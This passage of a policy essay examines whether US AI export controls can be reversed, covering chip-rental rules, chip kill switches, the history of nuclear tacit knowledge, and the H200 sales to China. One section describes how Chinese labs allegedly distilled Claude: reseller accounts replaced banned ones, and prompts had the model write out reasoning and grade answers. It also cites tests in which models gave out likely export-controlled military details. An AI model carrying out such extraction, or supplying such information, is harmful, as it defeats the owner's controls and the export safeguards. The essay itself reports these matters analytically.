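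BIS's November rule restricts this trade by requiring a licence for chips when the exporter knows they are going to data centres that serve Chinese companies or their subsidiaries on a large scale. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's maximum computing speed. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

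Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Exports to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Renting computing power to Chinese companies is also exempt if they use it only for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

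National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. A foreign data centre needs a new licence if, after receiving its chips, it starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. A data centre that was already renting out that much must get a licence within the 90 days allowed or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

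As that penalty shows, the United States can influence the use of chips it no longer controls by threatening to stop the owner from getting more. The threat is strong against an operator in Malaysia that wants to buy the next generation of NVIDIA chips, but weak against one that doesn't expect to be allowed to buy them. Cutting a buyer off more completely therefore gives it less reason to obey rules about the chips it already owns.

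### Why rented computing is easier to cut off

When a company rents computing power, the operator that holds the chips can close the company's account and cut off its access. The operator loses some income but can rent the same chips to another customer. When a company buys chips and installs them in its own building, no operator can cut off its access. Sanctions or a refusal of service can make the chips more expensive to run, but the owner can keep using them.

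Customers who lose access to rented computing power keep what they have already produced with it. If they have trained a model and downloaded the weights, closing the account won't remove them. Customers cut off partway through training may have saved copies of the unfinished model and be able to continue on other machines. A government can therefore stop future use of rented computing power, which it can't do with chips already sold, but it can't undo past use in either case.

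The data centre's owner and location also matter. The American government can give orders to an American operator much more easily than to a foreign one. A Malaysian company's data centre in Johor has to follow Malaysian law, and the United States can influence it mainly because the company needs American chips. If a Chinese company's subsidiary owns the data centre, the chips are effectively sold to a Chinese company even though they never enter China.

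BIS's authority over renting is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, since the provider shipped nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate renting. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been restricted since 2023. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable. An operator might therefore go to court instead of closing its customers' accounts.

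Even if BIS wins, its claim that past rentals were violations may discourage future buyers. Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia bought their chips believing that they could lawfully rent them to Chinese customers. If the United States can declare years later that this was a violation, buyers elsewhere may worry that it will do the same to their own business. Some may pay more for a supplier whose government makes no such claims.

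### Making a sale partly reversible

Several proposals would give the American government or the manufacturer more control over chips after delivery, ranging from checking where a chip is to switching it off.

#### Location verification

A chip can help prove its location by answering a message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second, it can't be more than 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 thousandths for the round trip. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip also needs a secret key to sign its answers, or another computer near the server could answer in its place.

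The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. The original bill gives the Commerce Department six months to impose the requirement, obliges exporters to report chips that have been diverted or tampered with, and directs the department to study further security features. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators that can show where their chips are. This would help honest operators keep track of their equipment, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

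Location verification works best against smuggling, because it can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shenzhen. It does little about the trade that BIS restricted in May and November, because a chip in Malaysia will pass the test whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese technology company is using it. The November rule relies instead on the data centre's knowledge of its customers, and BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks those customers.

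A location check does not bring a chip back either. It lets the government learn sooner and more reliably that something has gone wrong, because the chip responds from the wrong place or stops responding. The government can then investigate, but its remedy is still to refuse the owner further sales.

#### Remote disabling

A switch that turned chips off remotely would come closer to making a sale reversible. The two main designs are a chip that stops working when it receives a signed command, and a chip that needs a new digital permit every few weeks and stops when the permit expires. An owner could evade the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Permits would be harder to evade because the owner would have to stay in contact with the issuer to renew them, but a fault or a lost connection could shut down a legitimate customer's chips.

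Either kind of switch would have to be built into the chip before sale. Adding it to new chips would not affect the hundreds of thousands that Chinese companies may already have bought through subsidiaries. An owner that feared being cut off could refuse a software update from the manufacturer that added the switch later. A state with skilled engineers and the chips in its own laboratories might also find a way to remove the switch, though doing this for tens of thousands of chips could be expensive.

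The security objection to a kill switch is that anyone who stole the signing key could shut down a great many chips at once, including those in hospitals, banks and the data centres of allied governments. NVIDIA made this argument in August 2025, when it said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Supporters can reply that phones and cars already receive signed instructions from their makers, and that issuing separate keys for different groups of chips would limit the damage from a theft. Even with separate keys, a country that depended on the chips would still be exposed to a failure it couldn't repair by itself.

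Using a switch to stop one customer would also cut off every other customer on the same chips, and a single data centre may serve thousands. The Fable 5 order similarly cut off American users along with foreign ones.

Buyers may object to the switch even if nobody steals the key, since the American government could use it in an unrelated dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged risks of tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any such features. If suspicion alone was enough to prompt a summons, an announced switch would probably drive some customers to Chinese chips or other suppliers.

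How much this matters depends on what the United States would do without the switch. If it would sell the same chips with no conditions, requiring the switch could drive away customers, and keeping foreign customers is one of the main reasons for selling. If it would refuse to sell at all, a buyer who accepts the switch is an extra customer, and one who rejects it is no worse off.

If a government mainly wants to be able to reverse its decision, renting out computing power already provides most of what a switch would, without any change to the chips. An American operator renting to a foreign company could identify the customer and close that one account if necessary. A foreign buyer has much the same reason to dislike renting as to dislike a switch, because somebody else can cut it off either way. On reversibility alone, sales deserved stricter treatment than rentals, but the November rule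 makes large rentals to Chinese companies subject to case-by-case review, which is also how BIS had been reviewing sales of the H200 to China since January.

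## Know-how

Know-how seems to be the clearest case of something a government cannot take back, but people can forget it, and some of it is hard to pass on. When a Chinese company loses access to rented computing power, its engineers keep what they learned from using it. For some skills, though, a rival can have complete instructions and still fail for years to master them.

### Written knowledge, skill and proof that it can be done

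Written knowledge includes papers, code and training recipes, which record the data and settings a developer used to train a model. It spreads as fast as people can copy a file, and once it is public nobody can remove it. Trying to suppress it can help it spread. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), written with Graham Spinardi, describes how the US Department of Energy sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing one writer's guesses about the hydrogen bomb's design. The department lost, and its lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses.

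Tacit knowledge is skill people gain through practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. It spreads slowly, mostly when people work side by side. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis describes the early spread of the cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, but physicists elsewhere often couldn't build one without help from somebody who had trained there. According to Dennis, American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good nuclear weapons designer. Tacit knowledge disappears if the people who have it retire without training anyone.

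People learn that something can be done as soon as somebody does it in public. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the Soviet Union had only a modest atomic research effort until the American bombs of 1945 proved that such weapons were feasible, and that Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that they could build a bomb too. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in 2025 that nearly matched the leading American ones with less computing power. Liu (2026) says in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that this upset the prevailing belief about how much was needed. Other developers learned that a more efficient method existed, even if they didn't yet know what it was. A government can hardly withhold such knowledge while a company sells access to a model, because customers can see what the model does.

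### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the strongest case against the claim that know-how is permanent. They argue that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. The textbooks and diagrams would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original work. They suggest that a break of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

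Part of their evidence is that the physicists who built the first bomb badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory's first plan called for fewer than fifty people, including secretaries. Within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the physics was already known, and much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives so precisely that their blast would squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides.

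MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former employees of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer programs only approximated a real explosion, and that they relied on judgement formed by years of designing and testing. Gusterson (2005) later described how this judgement became harder to rely on after testing ended. Replacing the glue in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team, because its members weren't sure the weapon would still work.

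The countries that tried to copy a bomb are the most direct test of the argument. If written instructions were enough, copying one should have been much quicker than inventing it.

- The Soviet Union had a detailed description and diagram of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for it. Soviet scientists took four years to make their copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken over the original. The leader of the design team said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work.
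- Britain had more than twenty scientists at Los Alamos during the war, and they wrote a manual from memory afterwards. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. The British needed five years, and ended up with a different design.
- The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to the written records of the first. Its first two bombs failed in 1953, one so badly that the tower holding it was left standing. Livermore had chosen to try a new design instead of copying, so this shows that records don't replace experience but says little about copying itself.
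- According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the complete design of a tested bomb. Pakistan still took several years to master it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise most of the objections to their argument. People would still know that a bomb was possible, and which designs had worked, so they could avoid many dead ends. The nuclear power industry would preserve some of the necessary skills. A group that wanted only one crude bomb might manage with much less skill than a state building an arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that such a group could use kitchen mixing bowls and commercial explosive, though he later put his name to a more cautious assessment.

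The timings are also weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their own plutonium while they designed the bomb, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing skill. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, even though the Soviet Union, France and China had little direct help from experienced designers. Many of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgement, but the minority who favoured a ban agreed with them about the role of tacit knowledge.

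Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems the fairest reading. It can delay a determined state by several years. That delay is useful to a government that wants time, and MacKenzie and Spinardi hope it would give inspectors a chance to detect a secret attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

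A government that regrets sharing its AI know-how, however, has little hope of seeing it uninvented. Skill fades when people stop using it, and a rival's engineers will not stop training models because the US government changes its policy. The nuclear history does suggest that a published recipe may give away less to a beginner than it appears to. But readers with similar training can fill in what the instructions leave out, so Chinese developers, who are only months behind the American leaders, can presumably make good use of such a recipe.

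### Soviet aid to China's bomb

The Soviet Union's help to China in the 1950s shows how much know-how can remain after a government stops sharing it. In a 1957 agreement, the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb. It never delivered one, and in 1960 it withdrew its technical experts. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, by the time the Soviet experts left, the Soviet Union had given China a nuclear reactor, a cyclotron and design data for a uranium separation plant, and had helped train thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. Recalling the experts could not undo any of this. China's first bomb used uranium, the material the plant was designed to separate.

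Soviet officials had been much more careful with the design of the bomb itself. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When two of them left in 1960, they shredded their papers so poorly that the Chinese could still read useful information about implosion, the method of squeezing the core. Chinese engineers still had to solve problems such as shaping the explosives and keeping bubbles out of the uranium castings themselves. Their programme took about nine years. It might have been faster with the promised prototype and slower without the training and equipment, but nobody can say by how much.

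Help with a civilian nuclear programme can have a similar effect. Dennis writes that India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seems to have applied some of what it learned from its civilian programme to weapons. A government may be able to destroy equipment that another country supplied, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981. But Iraq still had its scientists, and it turned to enriching uranium instead.

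### Researchers who move between countries

Researchers who change employers or countries take with them the kind of knowledge that is hardest to send in a file. Merle Tuve, a leading American physicist of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate when he wanted to build a cyclotron in Washington. More recently, Dennis reports, Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist who appears to have taught its engineers to make fast-acting detonators.

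One person usually knows only part of what a large project requires. Britain's scientists had worked in most divisions of Los Alamos but still lacked important skills when they got home. An AI researcher who has spent two years preparing training data at an American company may know little about keeping thousands of chips working together. A rival that recruits such a researcher gains most if it has a capable team that lacks only skill in preparing training data.

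American law regulates foreign researchers' access to knowledge more than their movement. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in important technical fields, and that an employee could break the rule by getting controlled information from a company's internal model. It recommends plans like those universities and defence companies already use, with staff screening and records of who used what.

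Such plans can limit what a researcher learns before leaving. Afterwards, the government can prosecute a theft of documents, but it can't make anybody forget how to diagnose a failing training run. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strict secrecy would drive foreign researchers away. Those researchers would take their skills with them, so a policy meant to keep know-how in the country could send some of it abroad.

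### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without hiring anyone who built it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its model Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
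|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

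According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This gave DeepSeek examples from which its own model could learn to reason. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. Claude's grades supplied some of the judgement that a developer might otherwise need from experienced people.

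#### How the companies responded

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded publicly or to media requests by publication. OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a congressional committee, and according to Liu, DeepSeek had not commented on those either.

When Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common,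 since developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and copying a competitor's model without permission, which Tian's point about common practice doesn't address.

In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claims about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

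Anthropic's February account is more detailed. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on their chips, and its post describes the records without reproducing them. American agencies issued their own advisory in September accusing six Chinese companies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Chinese companies therefore plausibly copied Claude's answers on a large scale, but it is unclear how much this improved their models.

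#### Why closing the accounts comes too late

The owner of a hosted model can cut off access to it but can't take back the answers it has already given. A company that distils the model saves those answers and trains its own model on them. Its model can then produce similar answers without contacting the original. If the owner closes the company's accounts, the company can't collect more answers, but its model keeps what it has learned. If the company then publishes its model's weights, they become as hard to recall as any other published weights. Anthropic says the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

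Distillation transfers less than stealing the weights would. The copying company gets the abilities its prompts targeted, but doesn't learn how the owner built the model or how to build a better one. It has to repeat the process when the owner releases a new model, as MiniMax allegedly did. Cutting off access can therefore still slow a rival, as long as the owner can detect false accounts faster than resellers can replace them.

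Anyone trying to prevent copying may have to act quickly. When Kratsios made his accusation, Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days in June and about three weeks in July. If he was right, a few weeks of hosted access were enough for large-scale copying. Anthropic argues that chip restrictions also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to distill at that scale.

### When models do the engineering

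Skill that once belonged to a few people can become part of a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine and train people to operate it. Buying equipment isn't always enough, though. Before 1991 Iraq bought furnaces, presses and other equipment for a nuclear weapon, and it had ample computing power, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled people still held it back.

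Building an AI model probably takes less tacit skill than building a bomb. Almost all the work happens on computers, where engineers can record each experiment and copy each other's code exactly, whereas Soviet engineers could not copy an explosive casting that way. Tacit skill is more likely to matter in deciding which experiments are worth running, or in noticing early that an expensive training run is going wrong. It is uncertain how much of this a model can take over, partly because people find it hard to describe what they know tacitly.

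As models do more of the engineering, more of the skill will be in their weights, and whether a government can withdraw that skill will depend on who holds the weights. If a foreign company relies on a hosted American model to write its code and run its experiments, the model's owner can cut it off, and the company's own engineers may never have learned to do the work. Something similar happened to American weapons designers, who came to trust their computer programs more when they stopped testing for three years from 1958. One of them recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A later test showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons.

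If a rival has the weights, however, it also has the skill and can run as many copies as its machines allow. It no longer needs to spend ten years training each expert. Distillation could transfer part of that skill. Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, which are much the same abilities a model needs for engineering work.

A hosted model can also teach people directly. Just Security describes tests in which models from four leading American developers answered straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably fall under American arms export controls in at least one category, though the testers didn't build anything to check whether the information was correct. The article predicts that future models will act as technical consultants that can troubleshoot a design and explain what went wrong. Soviet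 and Chinese engineers lacked this kind of help when they had only documents. Good advice would shorten the delay now caused by a lack of tacit knowledge, and people would keep what they learned after the model's owner closed their accounts.

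## Lifting a restriction and what it restores

The argument for withholding AI first also depends on a government being able to relax a restriction later. Legally it can, and the American government has done so several times. But a government usually relaxes a restriction to regain something, such as sales or influence over the companies that build on its technology, and it can't order foreigners to buy that technology or build on it. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the H200, a chip it had previously barred. Less than a year later NVIDIA stopped shipping the chip to China, although it still had American permission.

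### The H200 from approval to halt

By then China had shown little interest in a weaker chip, the H20. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. NVIDIA and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from the newly permitted sales. According to UNN's *Trump announced talks between Nvidia and China after meeting with Xi Jinping*, Beijing responded coolly because it wanted Chinese chipmakers to catch up, and NVIDIA said it had exported no H20s since the agreement.

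The H200 was roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), and no Chinese chip matched it. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials seem to have concluded that a complete ban was speeding up China's work on its own chips. They hoped to slow that work by selling the H200 while withholding the newer Blackwell chips. NVIDIA had to send each chip from the factory in Taiwan through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25 per cent duty there. The January 2026 rule added the conditions on American supply, customer security and total volume.

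China's government had not agreed to any of this. Its officials held emergency meetings in December and considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. In January customs agents were told to block the chip, according to Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, a commentator's newsletter. Jordamøn adds that the two governments' conditions contradicted each other, because the United States required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to buy NVIDIA chips only for their operations abroad. In April Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, confirmed that NVIDIA had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

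The American side was slow as well. NVIDIA says the review and licensing process took more than half a year, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Even after a government announces the end of a ban, each buyer still has to wait if case-by-case review replaces it.

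The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, eight months after the approval. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many went to Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs authority. It may have been the only place where a company could satisfy both governments. But Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

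Chinese companies themselves were eager to buy H200 chips. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian report relaying Reuters, puts their early orders at almost three times NVIDIA's stock, at about $27,000 a chip. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* and Financial Express both give figures for what happened afterwards.

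| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early orders from Chinese companies | Over 2 million H200s | ServerNews |
| American licence applications, to 11 May 2026 | Over 3.4 million, including AMD's comparable chip | WFTV |
| American approvals, to 11 May 2026 | 879,868, including AMD's | WFTV |
| Total that Beijing might let in, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 | CNA |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | CNA |
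| NVIDIA's sales to China in the quarter to 25 October | About 89,000, if the whole $2.4 billion came from H200s at $27,000 each | Financial Express |

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $27,000 each, that many chips would cost about $16 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion NVIDIA reported for the quarter, which also includes other Hopper products. Either NVIDIA had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the sources overestimated. Either way, far fewer chips had reached the mainland than the United States had approved. One source told Reuters that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

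NVIDIA gave no reason when it announced its halt on 17 November, but several are plausible. Beijing was letting in few of the chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under investigation for smuggling chips to China. NVIDIA was also setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. American law doesn't explain the halt, because a spokesperson said shipments had stopped despite the approvals.

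#### After the halt

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen two days later. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was asked about NVIDIA's halt the day after the meeting, he said, "I wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy". The H200 was therefore still legal to sell to approved Chinese customers, but NVIDIA, its only maker, wasn't shipping it.

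NVIDIA reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and their Senate leader promised to investigate NVIDIA's executives and the administration. Republicans were also impatient, and Senator Tom Cotton said Congress would pass export-control bills "one way or the other", according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia's Jensen Huang comeback doesn't end 'malicious' risks from US*.

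KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told the committee on 3 December that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" NVIDIA's place in geopolitics. A government can relax a restriction on its own authority, but it can't promise buyers that its successors will do the same. A Chinese company deciding whether to design its next data centre around American chips would therefore have to consider whether the permission to sell them would survive the next Congress.

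### Would China have refused the chips anyway?

Jordamøn thinks the United States taught China not to rely on American chips. It restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened its rules each year until early 2025, then abandoned one set of rules and partly relaxed another. No company can plan its supplies around permission that changes so often. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, complains in the *Global Times* article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* that Washington eases its controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses". *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper and has reason to blame Washington, but Washington did ban sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allow them again within three months.

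Other evidence suggests that China would have tried to replace American chips whatever the United States did. It set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. A third fund, worth $47.5 billion, followed in May 2024, before Trump offered the H200. By January 2026 Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers.

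Graylin and Rosenwasser draw a different conclusion from the refusal. They argue that a country in an all-out race to build the most capable AI would not turn down the better chip, so China can't be in one. They may be right, but a government that expected a long race might also give up some computing power now to have its own chip supply later, especially if it thought the United States might cut it off at a critical moment.

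Comparing China's behaviour before and after the American restrictions doesn't show whether they turned Beijing against importing AI chips. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy NVIDIA's best chips, and Beijing didn't stop them. But the companies had few Chinese AI chips to buy instead, so even a government determined to become self-sufficient would have had little to gain from blocking imports.

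Beijing's rationing of the H200 is more informative. It was prepared to let companies buy limited numbers for training models but wanted them to run models on Chinese processors. It seems to be protecting its own chipmakers where their products are good enough and allowing imports where they aren't. China is still interested in American technology. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful NVIDIA graphics card that American rules allow. On China's unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000.

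China already aimed to replace American chips with its own, and the American restrictions probably made that aim more urgent. The cost of withholding chips depends on how much difference the restrictions made. If Beijing would have pushed American chips out anyway once Chinese ones were adequate, the restrictions cost American companies some years of sales in a market they were going to lose. If Beijing would otherwise have let Chinese companies keep buying American chips, the restrictions may have cost American companies that market for good. The evidence fits something in between, in which Beijing might have pursued its aim more slowly without the restrictions.

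Much of the H200's difficulty arises because chips have to pass through customs. If the American government withheld a model's weights and later allowed their publication, people abroad could download them within hours, and foreign governments would find them much harder to keep out than chips. Many people might have settled on another model by then, but they could try the released one without anyone's permission. Relaxing a restriction on weights should therefore restore more than relaxing one on chips.

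### Does withholding chips build up competitors?

Huang has long argued that restrictions on NVIDIA help its competitors. He said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argues, according to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*, that restrictions encourage companies such as Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to develop alternatives while shutting American companies out of the world's second-largest economy. Huang has a financial interest in selling these chips, but others without that interest have made similar arguments.

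According to this argument, when Chinese companies can't buy NVIDIA's chips, they buy Huawei's, even if these are worse. Huawei earns money to spend on research, and its factories get better with practice. Its customers rewrite their software for its chips and report the faults they find. After several years, the chips may be good enough that customers don't want to switch back when the restriction ends, and Huawei can begin selling them abroad.

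If this is right, withholding chips has a permanent effect for the same reason that sharing know-how does. Huawei's engineers won't forget what they learned while replacing American products. Anyone who counts the irreversible spread of know-how against diffusion should also count this learning against denial.

Huawei's business has grown during the restrictions. Jordamøn reports that the company expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and aimed to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips by the end of the year. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed large orders for Ascend chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response to the controls as a national effort to do without Western semiconductor technology. But Huawei might have grown even without the controls, given how much the Chinese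 government was already spending.

Beijing's behaviour is better evidence for Huang's view. Chinese officials hesitated over the H200 partly because they feared imports would slow the domestic industry. They were well placed to judge, and evidently thought American sales would take business from Huawei. The American officials who approved the sales expected and wanted the same effect.

The usual reply to Huang is that China's programme would continue whatever the United States sold. Beijing's hesitation also supports this reply, since selling more chips could weaken Huawei only if Beijing let them in. Beijing can limit imports, and it has a reason to do so whenever they begin to hurt Huawei. The H200 approval offered Chinese companies hundreds of thousands of chips, but the Chinese government decided how many would compete with Huawei's.

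Some defenders of the restrictions also doubt that Huawei will become a serious competitor soon. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, rejects Huang's claim that China is only "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking and points to signs that the controls are working. One reason is that the United States has restricted chipmaking machines as well as chips. Ball (2025) recalls in *Testimony by Dean W. Ball* that Trump persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei could have every customer in China and still be unable to make enough good chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has had to use an older type of lithography for its best processes, though Jordamøn notes that it planned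 to double its output of one of those processes in 2026.

#### The risk outside China

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that if American chips were only slightly better than Huawei's, the many Huawei devices already in use abroad would encourage other countries to build their AI systems entirely from Huawei's products. To prevent this, it recommends limiting China's economic incentive to speed up its work on AI chips.

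The condition in this argument had not been met by late 2026. In November Chinese chips still couldn't match the H200 in some respects, according to CNA, and the H200 was two generations behind NVIDIA's leading chips. Huawei would need to close much of that gap before foreign buyers with free access to NVIDIA's chips would choose Huawei's for their performance. It might win sooner in countries that can't get the American chips they want, because it doesn't have to compete with NVIDIA there. That makes restrictions on third countries more dangerous for American suppliers than restrictions on China alone.

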